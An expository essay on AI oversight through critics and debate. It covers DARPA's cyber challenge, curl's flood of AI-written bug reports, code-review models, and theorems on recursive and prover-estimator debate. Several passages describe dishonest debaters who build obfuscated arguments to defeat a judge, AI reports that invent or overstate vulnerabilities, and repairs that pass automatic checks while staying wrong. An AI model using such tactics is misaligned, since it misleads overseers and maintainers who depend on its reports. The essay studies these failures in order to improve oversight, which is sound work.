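If an input makes a program crash or write outside its memory, the program has a fault, even if no one knows what the correct output should be. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, built its AI Cyber Challenge around such inputs. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours to find vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real open-source software.

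*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring system that gave credit for finding a vulnerability only if a system submitted an input that triggered it. Such an input earned one or two points, depending on how early it was submitted, and a working repair earned three to six. Inaccurate submissions reduced a team's score on the whole challenge, by 6% if half its submissions were accurate and by 13% if 40% were.

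These penalties are mild, but a small penalty is enough when the checker catches nearly every bluff. They still moved one team, Theori, from second place to third.

Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, of which DARPA counted 18 and Zhang, Park and colleagues counted 25. Not all of the planted vulnerabilities were hard to find, since an ordinary fuzzer, a program that bombards software with automatically varied inputs, found 34 of them in later laboratory tests.

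Even a crash can be hard to check. One vulnerability crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some teams' systems ran it once, saw no crash and discarded valid evidence. Another vulnerability was an arithmetic overflow that the usual memory-error detector does not report, and only one team used a detector that does. In both cases, the critic had found a real fault and an input that triggered it, but the check was too weak to confirm it.

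The contest also tested whether the systems could judge other people's objections. The organisers sent out 13 alerts of the kind that code-scanning tools produce, 8 valid and 5 invalid. Three teams relied mainly on matching each alert to a crash they had found. Without a match, they could not say that the alert was false, because they might have missed the input that would trigger the crash. One of these teams assessed only one alert, and another matched two invalid alerts to real crashes that did not support them. Two teams that relied on a language model's judgment assessed all 13 and got 10 and 9 right.

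Repairs were much weaker evidence than crashes. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave two coding agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the inputs that triggered the vulnerabilities. They kept the repairs that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, and then had two people review them. Of these repairs, 37.7% from one agent and 45.6% from the other were still wrong. Some agents stopped an infinite loop by arbitrarily limiting the number of repetitions. Another repair prevented a crash in image software but produced the wrong colours at the edges. Such a repair would pass all the automatic checks if a critic offered it as a correction.

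### Bug reports at curl

The maintainers of curl, a program and library for transferring data with around thirty billion installations, have received many objections, both unsupported and well supported. From April 2019, the project paid people who reported security vulnerabilities. For years, more than 15% of the reports were confirmed, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development. He blamed the many worthless AI-written reports and a decline in the quality of human ones.

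These reports took much more effort to refute than to write. Each one occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. At a confirmation rate of 5%, that is at least 30 person-hours per real vulnerability. Long, well-written reports wasted the most time, because the maintainers could dismiss obvious nonsense in minutes.

The curl maintainers banned senders and closed reports as invalid, which lowered the sender's reputation on HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports. Both penalties failed because senders could open new accounts. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports that Stenberg also made senders declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Penalties should work better in debate than they did at curl, because a critic in training cannot escape them by opening a new account.

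Proposed changes to curl's code did not cause the same trouble. About 200 automated jobs test each proposed change, and nobody at curl has to look at it until it passes. The vulnerability reports had no comparable filter. The project stopped paying for them at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit what Stenberg called "made up lies".

By April, the worthless reports had almost disappeared. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the confirmation rate was back to 15–16%, although reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all of them now involved AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg adds that the reports often come with good reproducers (scripts or inputs that trigger the problem), which used to be hard to produce.

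Curl had also stopped paying, and the models had improved, so it would be wrong to credit the reproducers alone. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, so curl's decision cannot be the whole explanation. Better models are probably a large part of it.

A batch of reports from November 2026 gives a better idea of what reproducers can and cannot do. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for vulnerabilities, sent curl 45 alleged vulnerabilities with reproducers. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gives the maintainers' initial verdicts, which can be compared with those on the 477 reports from the first five and a half years of the reward programme.

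| Maintainers' verdict | Reports from 2019 to 2024 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Ordinary bug | 19.4% | 80.0% |
| Neither | 65.3% | 8.9% |

A far smaller share of the reports described no actual bug, but the share that described real vulnerabilities was no higher. The maintainers had also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the second figure somewhat. In Stenberg's view, the reports were of high quality but far too often labeled bugs as vulnerabilities. A reproducer can prove that curl behaves unexpectedly, but not that an attacker could use that behavior to harm anyone.

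One of the 45 reports recommended replacing curl's correct behaviour with the behaviour the report warned against, which would have created the vulnerability. Running a reproducer cannot expose this kind of mistake unless somebody knows which behaviour is correct.

In May 2026, an earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one and classified another as an ordinary bug. The other three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, so the program was behaving as specified. By October, many reports relied on strange sequences of options that real users were unlikely to try. The maintainers could not dismiss these quickly, because each sequence did produce something odd.

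Reproducers are most valuable when the fault is serious and hard to believe. In 2026, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years. A malicious server could interrupt an upload so that curl later used memory it had already released, and under rare conditions the server could then run its own code on the user's machine. The report included a complete environment in which anyone could reproduce the attack, whereas verifying it by reading the code would take a long time.

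### OpenAI's code reviewer

The code reviewer that OpenAI gives to programmers can run code, but it does not have to attach a failing test to every comment. In symbols, Trębacz and colleagues' test for whether a comment is worth making is

P(correct) × benefit − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0.

Suppose that catching a bug saves a programmer 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm does harm equal to another 20 minutes of lost time. With these invented numbers, a comment is worth making only if its chance of being right is above 37.5%. If the comment came with a test that cut the checking time to one minute, the threshold would fall to about 26%.

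Trębacz and colleagues compared a reviewer that could see only the proposed change with one that could also search the whole codebase and run code. With this access, GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, which is notable because precision and recall usually trade off against each other. The comparison does not separate the effect of running code from that of seeing more of it, but both let the reviewer test a suspicion before reporting it. Training specifically for code review improved the results further.

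Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments. The figure was 46% for changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding model. These rates are only a rough measure of accuracy, because a programmer may follow bad advice or ignore good advice. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

### Wrong tests and faults that no test catches

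A test is a claim about what a program should do, and the critic that writes it can be wrong. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) treats the rate of such errors as something to measure, and allows at most 2% of the tests that a program fails to be wrong. A rule that automatically upholds every failing test would reward a critic for inventing requirements, much as an ordinary judge rewards it for inventing bugs.

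Tests written by people have the same problem. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review repairs that look plausible but may be wrong. Most of the reviewers' false alarms concerned behaviour that the project's official repair shares. In nine cases, the official repair had the same defect, so the reviewer had arguably found a real fault. In two others, the repair had failed a test that checked only an implementation detail. Haiku, one of the Claude models, accepted 28 wrong repairs, but 16 of those reviews named the defect. Haiku may have accepted these repairs because the bug report never specified the behaviour that the tests required.

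A debate could deal with wrong tests by letting the proposer contest them. The proposer might object that the input breaks one of the task's rules, or that the expected output is wrong. A program can check the first objection if the task states its rules precisely. For the second, the judge again has to interpret the task, but only for a single input.

Automatic test generation works best when the right output is easy to specify. *Aletheia* (2026) notes that existing methods struggle to cover all of a program's behaviour and to determine what should happen in open-ended tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that reviewers still have to infer unwritten requirements and judge interactions that no test covers.

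Tests often miss poor design. A program may give the right output for every input and still be so tangled that the next programmer will break it. At curl, automated reviewers often find problems after human reviewers have no more objections, but Stenberg still relies on people to protect the program's overall structure. If only failing tests counted as evidence, a critic would have to accept badly designed code that works, and a proposer trained against that critic would have no incentive to improve the design.

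### Critiques in a library of proofs

Proof assistants come closest to removing the need for a judge. If the proposer has to supply a formal proof, a program checks every step, and the critic only has to check whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. But much research mathematics is still informal, so models have to judge other models' arguments there.

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) studied a system of this kind as it worked on an open problem. Two parties exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and the problem is to find what share the adversary can erase before the message is lost. Mathematicians know the answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3. In three runs totaling 186 hours, models wrote attempted proofs, three other models reviewed the attempts presented as successful, and a separate component collected useful intermediate results (lemmas) in a shared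 library.

A proof needed approval from all three reviewers, and none of the 12 they received got it. In 10 of those cases, approval was impossible because one reviewer had returned an error or an unreadable answer, which the system recorded as a rejection, and the operators saw nothing unusual. Marro and colleagues' definition of a valid critique avoids this mistake by separating "unresolved" from "rejected". Multiple reviewers were still needed, because Gemini approved three proofs presented as solutions to the problem, all of which GPT-5.4 rejected.

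The less obvious failure was in the lemma library, where the component that collected lemmas read the reviews as well as the proofs. It had instructions to accept only statements that the text both made and proved, and it took far fewer lemmas from fabricated proofs than from genuine ones. But the system had no check designed for the reviews, and 24 of the 93 lemmas added during the runs came from reviews of rejected proofs.

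One review refuted an argument by showing that the equation p = 1/2 − p/8 gives p = 4/9, not the 5/8 that the argument had claimed. The library stored this correction as a standalone lemma. A proof assistant would also have accepted it, because the arithmetic is right. But the equation came from the rejected argument, and a model that later found the lemma would have no indication that it was part of a refutation.

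Of the 1,469 answers the library returned to the models writing proofs, 11.8% cited at least one such lemma. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this did any harm. The lemmas taken from attempted proofs were also unverified, but they had not lost their context in the same way.

A debate system that reuses upheld objections, for instance as training data or as advice to later proposers, could make the same mistake. Xu and colleagues suggest either taking no lemmas from critiques or labelling each one with the argument it refutes. The second option keeps whatever is useful in the critiques, and their system already stored each lemma's source but didn't use that information when deciding what to add.

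## Naming the faulty step in a long argument

When no program or proof assistant can check an answer, a critic can still name the step where the reasoning goes wrong. A judge who could not follow a whole argument may be able to check one step of it. Recursive debate is a procedure for finding that step. In each round, the proposer breaks the disputed claim into smaller claims that together imply it, the critic picks one to challenge as false, and the next round is about that claim. The debate ends when the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check.

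*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. The proposer submits a large change to a program, and the critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function on that input. The critic disputes a single line of the trace, a call to a library, and the proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production system uses a different version of the library. The judge now only has to check which version the production system uses.

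If the original claim is false and the breakdown is valid, at least one of the smaller claims must be false, so an honest critic always has a false claim to challenge. If the original claim is true, an honest proposer can break it into smaller claims that are all true. The exchange stays short because each round pursues only one of the smaller claims. When every claim splits in two, ten rounds narrow an argument of 1,024 steps to one step.

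### The PSPACE result

Irving and colleagues illustrate this procedure by counting primes. Suppose the proposer claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. It must then give a count for each half, such as 41,538 below 500,000 and 36,961 above. The two counts must add up to the total, so at least one of them is wrong, and the critic points to the upper half. The proposer then splits that count, and so on. After about 20 rounds, the dispute is about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime, without counting the primes.

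The general result uses terms from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the resources they need grow with the length of the question. Growth is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of that length. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where every "yes" answer has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer.

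The proof is short. By a standard theorem, the answer to a question q in PSPACE is "yes" exactly when a formula of this form is true:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

The formula is true if there is a first statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is a further statement x₂, and so on, with the quick test H accepting the result. The proposer chooses the statements marked ∃ ("there is"), the critic chooses those marked ∀ ("for every"), and H is the judge. The proposer can always win if the formula is true, and the critic can if it is false. A judge who reads only one model's answer, with no reply, can only handle problems in NP.

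Irving and colleagues assumed that both players have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, the critic must be able to count primes itself to know which half contains the miscount. The best algorithm they cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of up to n bits. For 200-bit numbers, the judge would follow about 200 rounds, while the critic would need around 2^100 steps to play them correctly. Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as "analogies only" and did not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

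### Knowing that an argument fails, but not where

Two years later, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that limited computing power causes trouble even in debates between people. They had been testing structured debates about physics problems and had fixed several other weaknesses. For example, debaters used to exploit ambiguous wording by deciding later what they had meant. Cross-examination fixed this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater (or, with people, a teammate) that had not seen how the debate continued. But Barnes and Christiano had no fix for the obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

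A simple example of an argument whose faulty step is hard to name uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest proposer who says that it is prime can choose some number X and claim that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false. To say which, it would have to learn something about where the factors are, and doing this for enough values of X would factor the number. Nobody has published an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer.

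Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would fool a judge, because the critic could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They were more worried about the physics debates, where they could construct an obfuscated argument for the wrong answer to every problem they studied and saw no way to tell these arguments from honest ones.

The proposer can follow this recipe without locating the error. It picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and has an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then argues for the subclaim and for the step from the subclaim to the answer. After many repetitions, the proposer is either defending something true or has accumulated false assumptions from which it can derive any conclusion.

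A version in formal logic shows how the error becomes hard to find. To defend a false claim F, the proposer picks a statement A that neither side can evaluate and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false: the implication if A is true, or A if A is false. The proposer can split each assertion again using a new statement of the same kind. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of them is false, and all are equally suspect.

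A judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because an honest one can look the same as a dishonest one. In one honest argument about a physics problem, the debaters already had about 30 claims after expanding less than half of the argument. The largest disagreement about any claim at the bottom was between probabilities of nearly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to expect.

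### Why a demand for the faulty step can defeat an honest critic

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the critic has time to inspect 20. If the faulty step looks no different from the others, the critic has a 2% chance of finding it. If an objection must name the faulty step to be upheld, this critic will therefore lose 98% of the time, even if it is certain that the conclusion is false.

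After 20 fruitless inspections, a guess has only a 1 in 980 chance of being right, so guessing loses on average if the penalty for a failed objection is more than about a thousandth of the reward for a successful one. A critic trained with such a penalty will learn to concede. That concession is very weak evidence that the argument is sound. If the judge initially thought the argument equally likely to be sound or to contain one faulty step, the critic's failed search should raise the judge's confidence in the argument from 50% to 50.5%.

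If a critic can win by saying only that an argument contains an error somewhere, a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct argument of 1,000 steps. Checking a few steps is unlikely to show the judge whether the critic is right, because almost all the steps in a faulty argument would be fine too. Shifting the burden of proof to the proposer doesn't solve this, because the proposer would have to go through every step to show that they are all right.

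The search is much easier if an argument can only be wrong when many of its steps are wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 steps are faulty, 20 random inspections find at least one of them about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be relied on only for arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors, and they believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind. They thought that limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces the problems that debate can settle from the complexity class PSPACE to MA. MA is much like NP, in that someone has to write out a complete proof, but the checker may use random choices.

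An expert can often know an answer without being able to prove it. A physicist who has solved hundreds of similar problems may recognise that an approach is going wrong, but that experience is not a step in the argument, and a judge cannot inspect it. Models also learn much of what they know from patterns in data, so a critic could often be in the same position.

### Doubly-efficient debate

One reply is to make the proposer write out everything. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which the honest player needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The basic version has three steps:

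1. The proposer writes the full record of its reasoning, in T steps.
2. The critic names one step and the earlier parts of the record on which it depends.
3. The judge checks that step alone.

This version combines the record with cross-examination, which lets the judge consult selected parts of the record instead of reading it all. If human judgements are consistent, the judge needs a fixed number of them, regardless of T. Each honest player has to work through the reasoning once, which takes time proportional to T log T.

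This evidence rule requires the critic to name the faulty step, and it works because the critic has enough time to find it. In the example of 1,000 steps, the critic could inspect all of them and show the judge the faulty one. The theorem also assumes that the critic can predict what a human would say about each step, since it has to recognise an error without asking anybody. Together, these two assumptions rule out obfuscation.

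People disagree, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also treated each judgement as a probability. In their example, a proposer reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in that study. If the critic objects, raters judge only whether the study has a clear flaw, and the proposer wins if the share who find one is close enough to three quarters.

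Small errors in many such predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion, so the theorem assumes that the computation is K-Lipschitz. This means that if every judgement's probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ. An honest proposer with a correct claim then wins at least 60% of the time, and a proposer with a false claim wins at most 40%. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens this gap.

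The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. The constant is enormous, however. In the protocol as written, the judge draws

r = 192 d² ln 100

samples for the disputed step, where d is 150K, rounded up. With K = 1, roughly the sensitivity of a computation that passes on a single human judgement, r is almost 20 million. With K = 10 it is about 2 billion. A practical version would have to use far fewer and accept a weaker guarantee. The savings also disappear for fragile arguments, because K can be as large as the number of steps.

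Brown-Cohen and Irving's group checked a version of the probabilistic theorem in Lean, a proof assistant, so there is little reason to doubt the mathematics. Its assumptions, however, may not fit real models and people well. The theorem does not establish that a model can predict human judgements accurately enough, or cover judges who are consistently wrong about certain questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) left both as open problems.

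Requiring debaters to write everything out may be just as limiting. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a model could have a short justification that another model can follow, while a version in steps that people can check might be far too long for any model to produce. The debaters would then have to use the short version as a guide and explore only part of the long one. This would be recursive debate again, with the same risk of obfuscation.

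### Giving probabilities instead of naming a step

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose, no longer requires the critic to say where the error is. The critic, called the estimator, gives probabilities, and the proposer, called the prover, has to say where those probabilities are wrong. Each debate proceeds as follows:

1. The proposer answers the question, and the critic states a probability that the claim under debate is true.
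2. The proposer says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into q smaller claims.
3. The critic gives a joint probability distribution over the smaller claims, covering every combination of true and false.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from this distribution and works out whether it would make the larger claim true.
5. The proposer picks one of the smaller claims, and the debate continues from step 2 with the critic's probability for that claim.
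6. At the bottom, a human judges the remaining claim.

In each round above the bottom, the proposer earns

ρ^(−k) × s × (outcome − p),

where p is the critic's earlier probability for the current claim. The outcome is 1 if the random combination makes the claim true and 0 otherwise. The sign s is +1 if the proposer called p too low, −1 if it called p too high, and 0 if it called p about right. The level k counts down from d to 0, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. At level 0, the human verdict replaces the random outcome. The proposer also receives a small initial reward, ρ^(−(d+1)), if a random draw from the critic's first estimate agrees with its answer. Whatever the proposer gains, the critic loses.

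These rewards let an honest critic resist an obfuscated argument. Imagine the 1,000 steps arranged in three levels, with ten claims under each claim. The conclusion is false because of one faulty step, and neither side can find it. The critic gives the conclusion a probability of 0, and spreads its doubt evenly below:

| Claims at this level | Probability that each is true |
|---|---|
| 1 (the conclusion) | 0 |
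| 10 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 (single steps) | 0.999 |

The critic's probabilities are consistent from level to level if its joint distribution assigns probability 1 to exactly one step being false. The proposer gets no initial reward because the critic has rejected its answer. If the proposer insists at every level that the critic is too pessimistic, it gains 0.001 at the bottom level in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining case, which averages to zero. The critic can therefore resist the argument without naming a faulty step.

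A proposer able to locate the fault could do better by steering the debate there and claiming that the critic's estimate is too high. The proof therefore lets the critic consult the proposer's strategy to construct probabilities that the proposer cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth, so the proposer has no error to exploit.

### When a correct argument is too delicate

A dishonest critic can give the same probabilities when all 1,000 steps are correct. The honest proposer says that the probabilities are too low, and a human confirms the step at the bottom, but the proposer gains only 0.001. If the designer had set ρ to 2, the initial reward against an honest critic would have been 1/16, or 0.0625. The critic can avoid almost all of that loss by denying the truth and assigning a little doubt to each step.

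Prover-estimator debate therefore guarantees a reward for honest proposers only if their arguments are stable. A breakdown of a claim into smaller claims is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion drawn from them is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and however the errors are correlated.

If a claim depends on all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10, because a 1% doubt about each can add up to a 10% doubt about the whole. Suppose instead that a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. To overturn the conclusion, at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong. A critic that denies the conclusion must therefore give the supporting studies, on average, at least a 25% chance of being wrong. This makes ρ 4, however many studies there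 are.

Setting ρ to 10 would protect the honest proposer in the 1,000-step example, but the guaranteed reward would fall to 1/10,000. Because individual rewards can be as large as 1, a training algorithm would need many debates to detect a guaranteed reward this small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) estimate that a useful signal requires around ρ^d debates, which is 1,000 in this case.

Their main theorem has two parts. If the proposer's model can answer every subclaim that comes up and its breakdowns are ρ-stable, an honest proposer can secure an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the critic does. In the other direction, for every strategy of the proposer there is a critic that limits the proposer's average reward to

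(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is as small as the designer likes, at a cost in computing power. The second part does not depend on stability, so a bad argument cannot win by being delicate. If both of the proposer's conditions hold on nearly all questions, a further theorem says that the proposer will answer more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly once both players have settled into suitable strategies. An ε of 1%, for example, would mean more than 95% correct.

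The computation the critic needs grows with 2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of subclaims per claim. With ten subclaims, 2^(3q) alone is about a billion, so q has to stay small. More seriously, the proof does not provide a way to build the critic. It describes a procedure that improves the critic's probabilities step by step, but each step needs the correct answers, which nobody has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that this procedure "cannot be run". They prove only that a suitable critic exists, and they leave it to ordinary training to find one.

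The critic also has to suit a particular proposer. The guarantee assumes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other finds the best response to it. In practice, this suggests updating the critic several times for each update of the proposer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that developers could tell from the proposer's average reward whether training had worked, but this is true only if the critic is close to its best response, because a proposer can also earn a high reward against a weak critic.

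Even under all these assumptions, the guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, not whether the judge reaches the right verdict on a given one. Mathematical proofs are a particularly poor fit for this protocol because a single faulty step usually invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use the protocol for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

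The original 2025 proof also contained an error in its definition of stability, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed. The definition above is the corrected one, from July 2026.

### A critic that chooses at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen, presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of argument. The proposer says which of its subclaims are true, and the critic no longer has to give probabilities. The critic can either show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case the proposer loses immediately, or choose a subclaim for the next round. If the debate reaches the bottom of the argument, the judge checks the last claim, and the proposer wins if its answer was right.

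Fractional block sensitivity measures the argument's sensitivity and equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable. To calculate it, the critic gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. The critic then picks one subclaim, with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the false subclaims have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ, so the critic picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

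Over d levels, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The following table shows this bound for three levels, if every claim in the debate rests on 99 papers.

| What the conclusion needs, and what the proposer claims | ρ | Chance of catching a false answer in one debate |
|---|---|---|
| All papers must support it, and all 99 do | 99 | At least 1 in 970,299 |
| Most papers must support it, and 50 do | 50 | At least 1 in 125,000 |
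| Most papers must support it, and 66 do | 3.9 | At least 1 in 59 |
| Most papers must support it, and 90 do | 2.2 | At least 1 in 11 |

In the third case, the critic would catch a false answer with 95% probability after about 175 debates. In each debate, the judge checks one of the 970,299 claims at the bottom of the argument. In the first two cases, a designer would set the limit on ρ low enough for the critic to reject the argument outright.

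Li, Xun and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate with a guarantee that holds for each question rather than only on average. In their version, honest play is also a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does, so the critic no longer has to find a response to a particular proposer. They expect this to make training more stable, but they have not trained any models.

The critic does not need to know whether any of the claims are true. A program could play the role, at least when the weights are easy to calculate, and it would never invent an error. It would also add no judgment of its own, and the guarantee does not use an expert critic's sense of which claims look suspicious. Like the obscurity claims in Marro and colleagues' definition of a critique, an objection that an argument is too sensitive can defeat an answer without showing that anything in it is false.

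The lower bound in the same paper explains why the critic in the earlier example could not do better. If an argument has d levels, each with a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that makes m human-judgement queries can improve its ability to tell a true conclusion from some false one by at most m/ρ^d. For the 1,000 steps in three levels of ten, ρ is 10, so 20 checks give an improvement of at most 20/1,000, or 2%. Changing the rules of debate cannot raise this limit unless the assumptions also change.

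One of these assumptions is that the critic can learn about a human judgement only by making a query, which counts towards m. The limit does not apply to a critic that can recognise a likely error from experience or exploit a relationship between the judgements. Li, Xun and colleagues present the result as a reason to look for protocols that use such knowledge. They also assume that the judge is always right about the claims at the bottom of the argument, and that everyone can verify that the smaller claims settle the larger one. An honest proposer still has to find a robust argument, and loses if it knows only a delicate one.

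### Can debaters learn to play this way?

All these theorems concern players that already have good strategies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, by Tosca Lechner and colleagues, studies how debaters could learn them. In its model, the debaters do not know how the judge decides. They face a series of questions, and after each debate they see only the verdict, not the true answer. The paper measures success by how many times the proposer answers incorrectly.

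Lechner and colleagues first show that the usual objective can fail. In their example, the proposer faces the same yes-or-no question every time and picks an answer and one of two arguments. One argument guarantees the right verdict, while with the other the verdict depends on the critic's reply. The proposer tries combinations at random and keeps one for as long as it wins.

For a critic that minimises its worst-case number of losses, every strategy is equally good, because the proposer might always have the unbeatable argument. The critic can therefore agree with everything. With probability one quarter, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, wins because the critic agrees, and stays wrong forever. On average, the proposer is wrong at least a quarter of the time, while its record of verdicts looks nearly perfect.

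The problem disappears in this example if the critic minimises regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided. The critic then attacks every answer, and the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. This result favours a critic that never concedes. The proposer can learn from such a critic because a correct answer with the right argument survives any reply.

Minimising regret does not always work, however. In another example, opposed debaters that both minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time, while debaters that cooperate to learn how the judge decides make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest exploring training with cooperating debaters. This is not a direct replacement for debate training, because the debaters would already have to aim for the right answer, which is what debate training is supposed to achieve.

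For cooperating debaters that make no random choices, Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension as the smallest limit the debaters can guarantee on their number of mistakes. It is infinite if they can guarantee no limit. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, k wrong labels add a little over k mistakes. In debate, for some problems with dimension d, k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. These are worst cases, in which the questions and wrong verdicts come at the least convenient times, but a judge that makes occasional errors may still cause more mistakes than its error rate suggests.

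The examples are small mathematical constructions, and the paper does not model how language models are trained. Guan and Hou tried prover-estimator debate with real models, using stories from the QuALITY collection and versions of Llama with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For the smallest model, the critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the proposer's behaviour hardly changed. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the proposer's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The critic gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, although it could read the story.

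Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training optimises, and they argue that larger models alone would not fix it. Their results do not establish this. The proposer could not produce sensible breakdowns, so the theorem's conditions never held, and more capable models might meet them. They also trained the critic to match a stronger model's labels instead of using the protocol's own rewards. The debates were shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test whether the protocol resists obfuscated arguments.

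## Whether the judge checks what the critic shows

A counterexample settles a dispute only if someone tests it. In most debate experiments, the judge is a language model that reads the transcript and cannot run anything. The judge in the grid puzzle was shown a failing input and still passed the program, with a stated confidence of 0.99. That transcript comes from experiments by Elasky and colleagues, who studied when a critic helps a weaker judge and when it makes no difference.

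### Five pairings of critic and judge

In each pairing, a stronger model played both the proposer and the critic, and a weaker model judged. Three pairings worked on 976 problems from programming contests. The other two worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. Unlike the judges in the hidden-story experiments, these judges could see the whole problem and the whole answer.

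The critic read the answer, decided whether to agree with it, and gave its reasons. In a full debate, both sides then made two rounds of speeches. For comparison, the same judges assessed the answer alone, the answer with the proposer's defence (open consultancy), and the answer with only the critic's first statement.

Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 above consultancy in three of the five pairings. On the puzzles, the gain was 14.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, and 15.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge. On code, Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B as judge gained 14.0 points under the original judge prompt and 7.3 under a simpler one, and Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the robust figure. In the other two code pairings, the differences were +1.4 and −0.2 points. The experiment could have missed a true gain of three to five points in those two pairings,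 but not a gain as large as in the other three.

The share of answers that each reader misjudged shows where the gains came from.

| Critic / judge | Judge, answer alone | Judge, with proposer's defence | Critic's own verdicts | Judge, after one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, puzzles | 24.2% | 19.2% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, puzzles | 37.0% | 30.3% | 21.9% | 20.0% |
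| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 21.7% | 19.5% | 10.7% | 11.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 16.7% | 18.1% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
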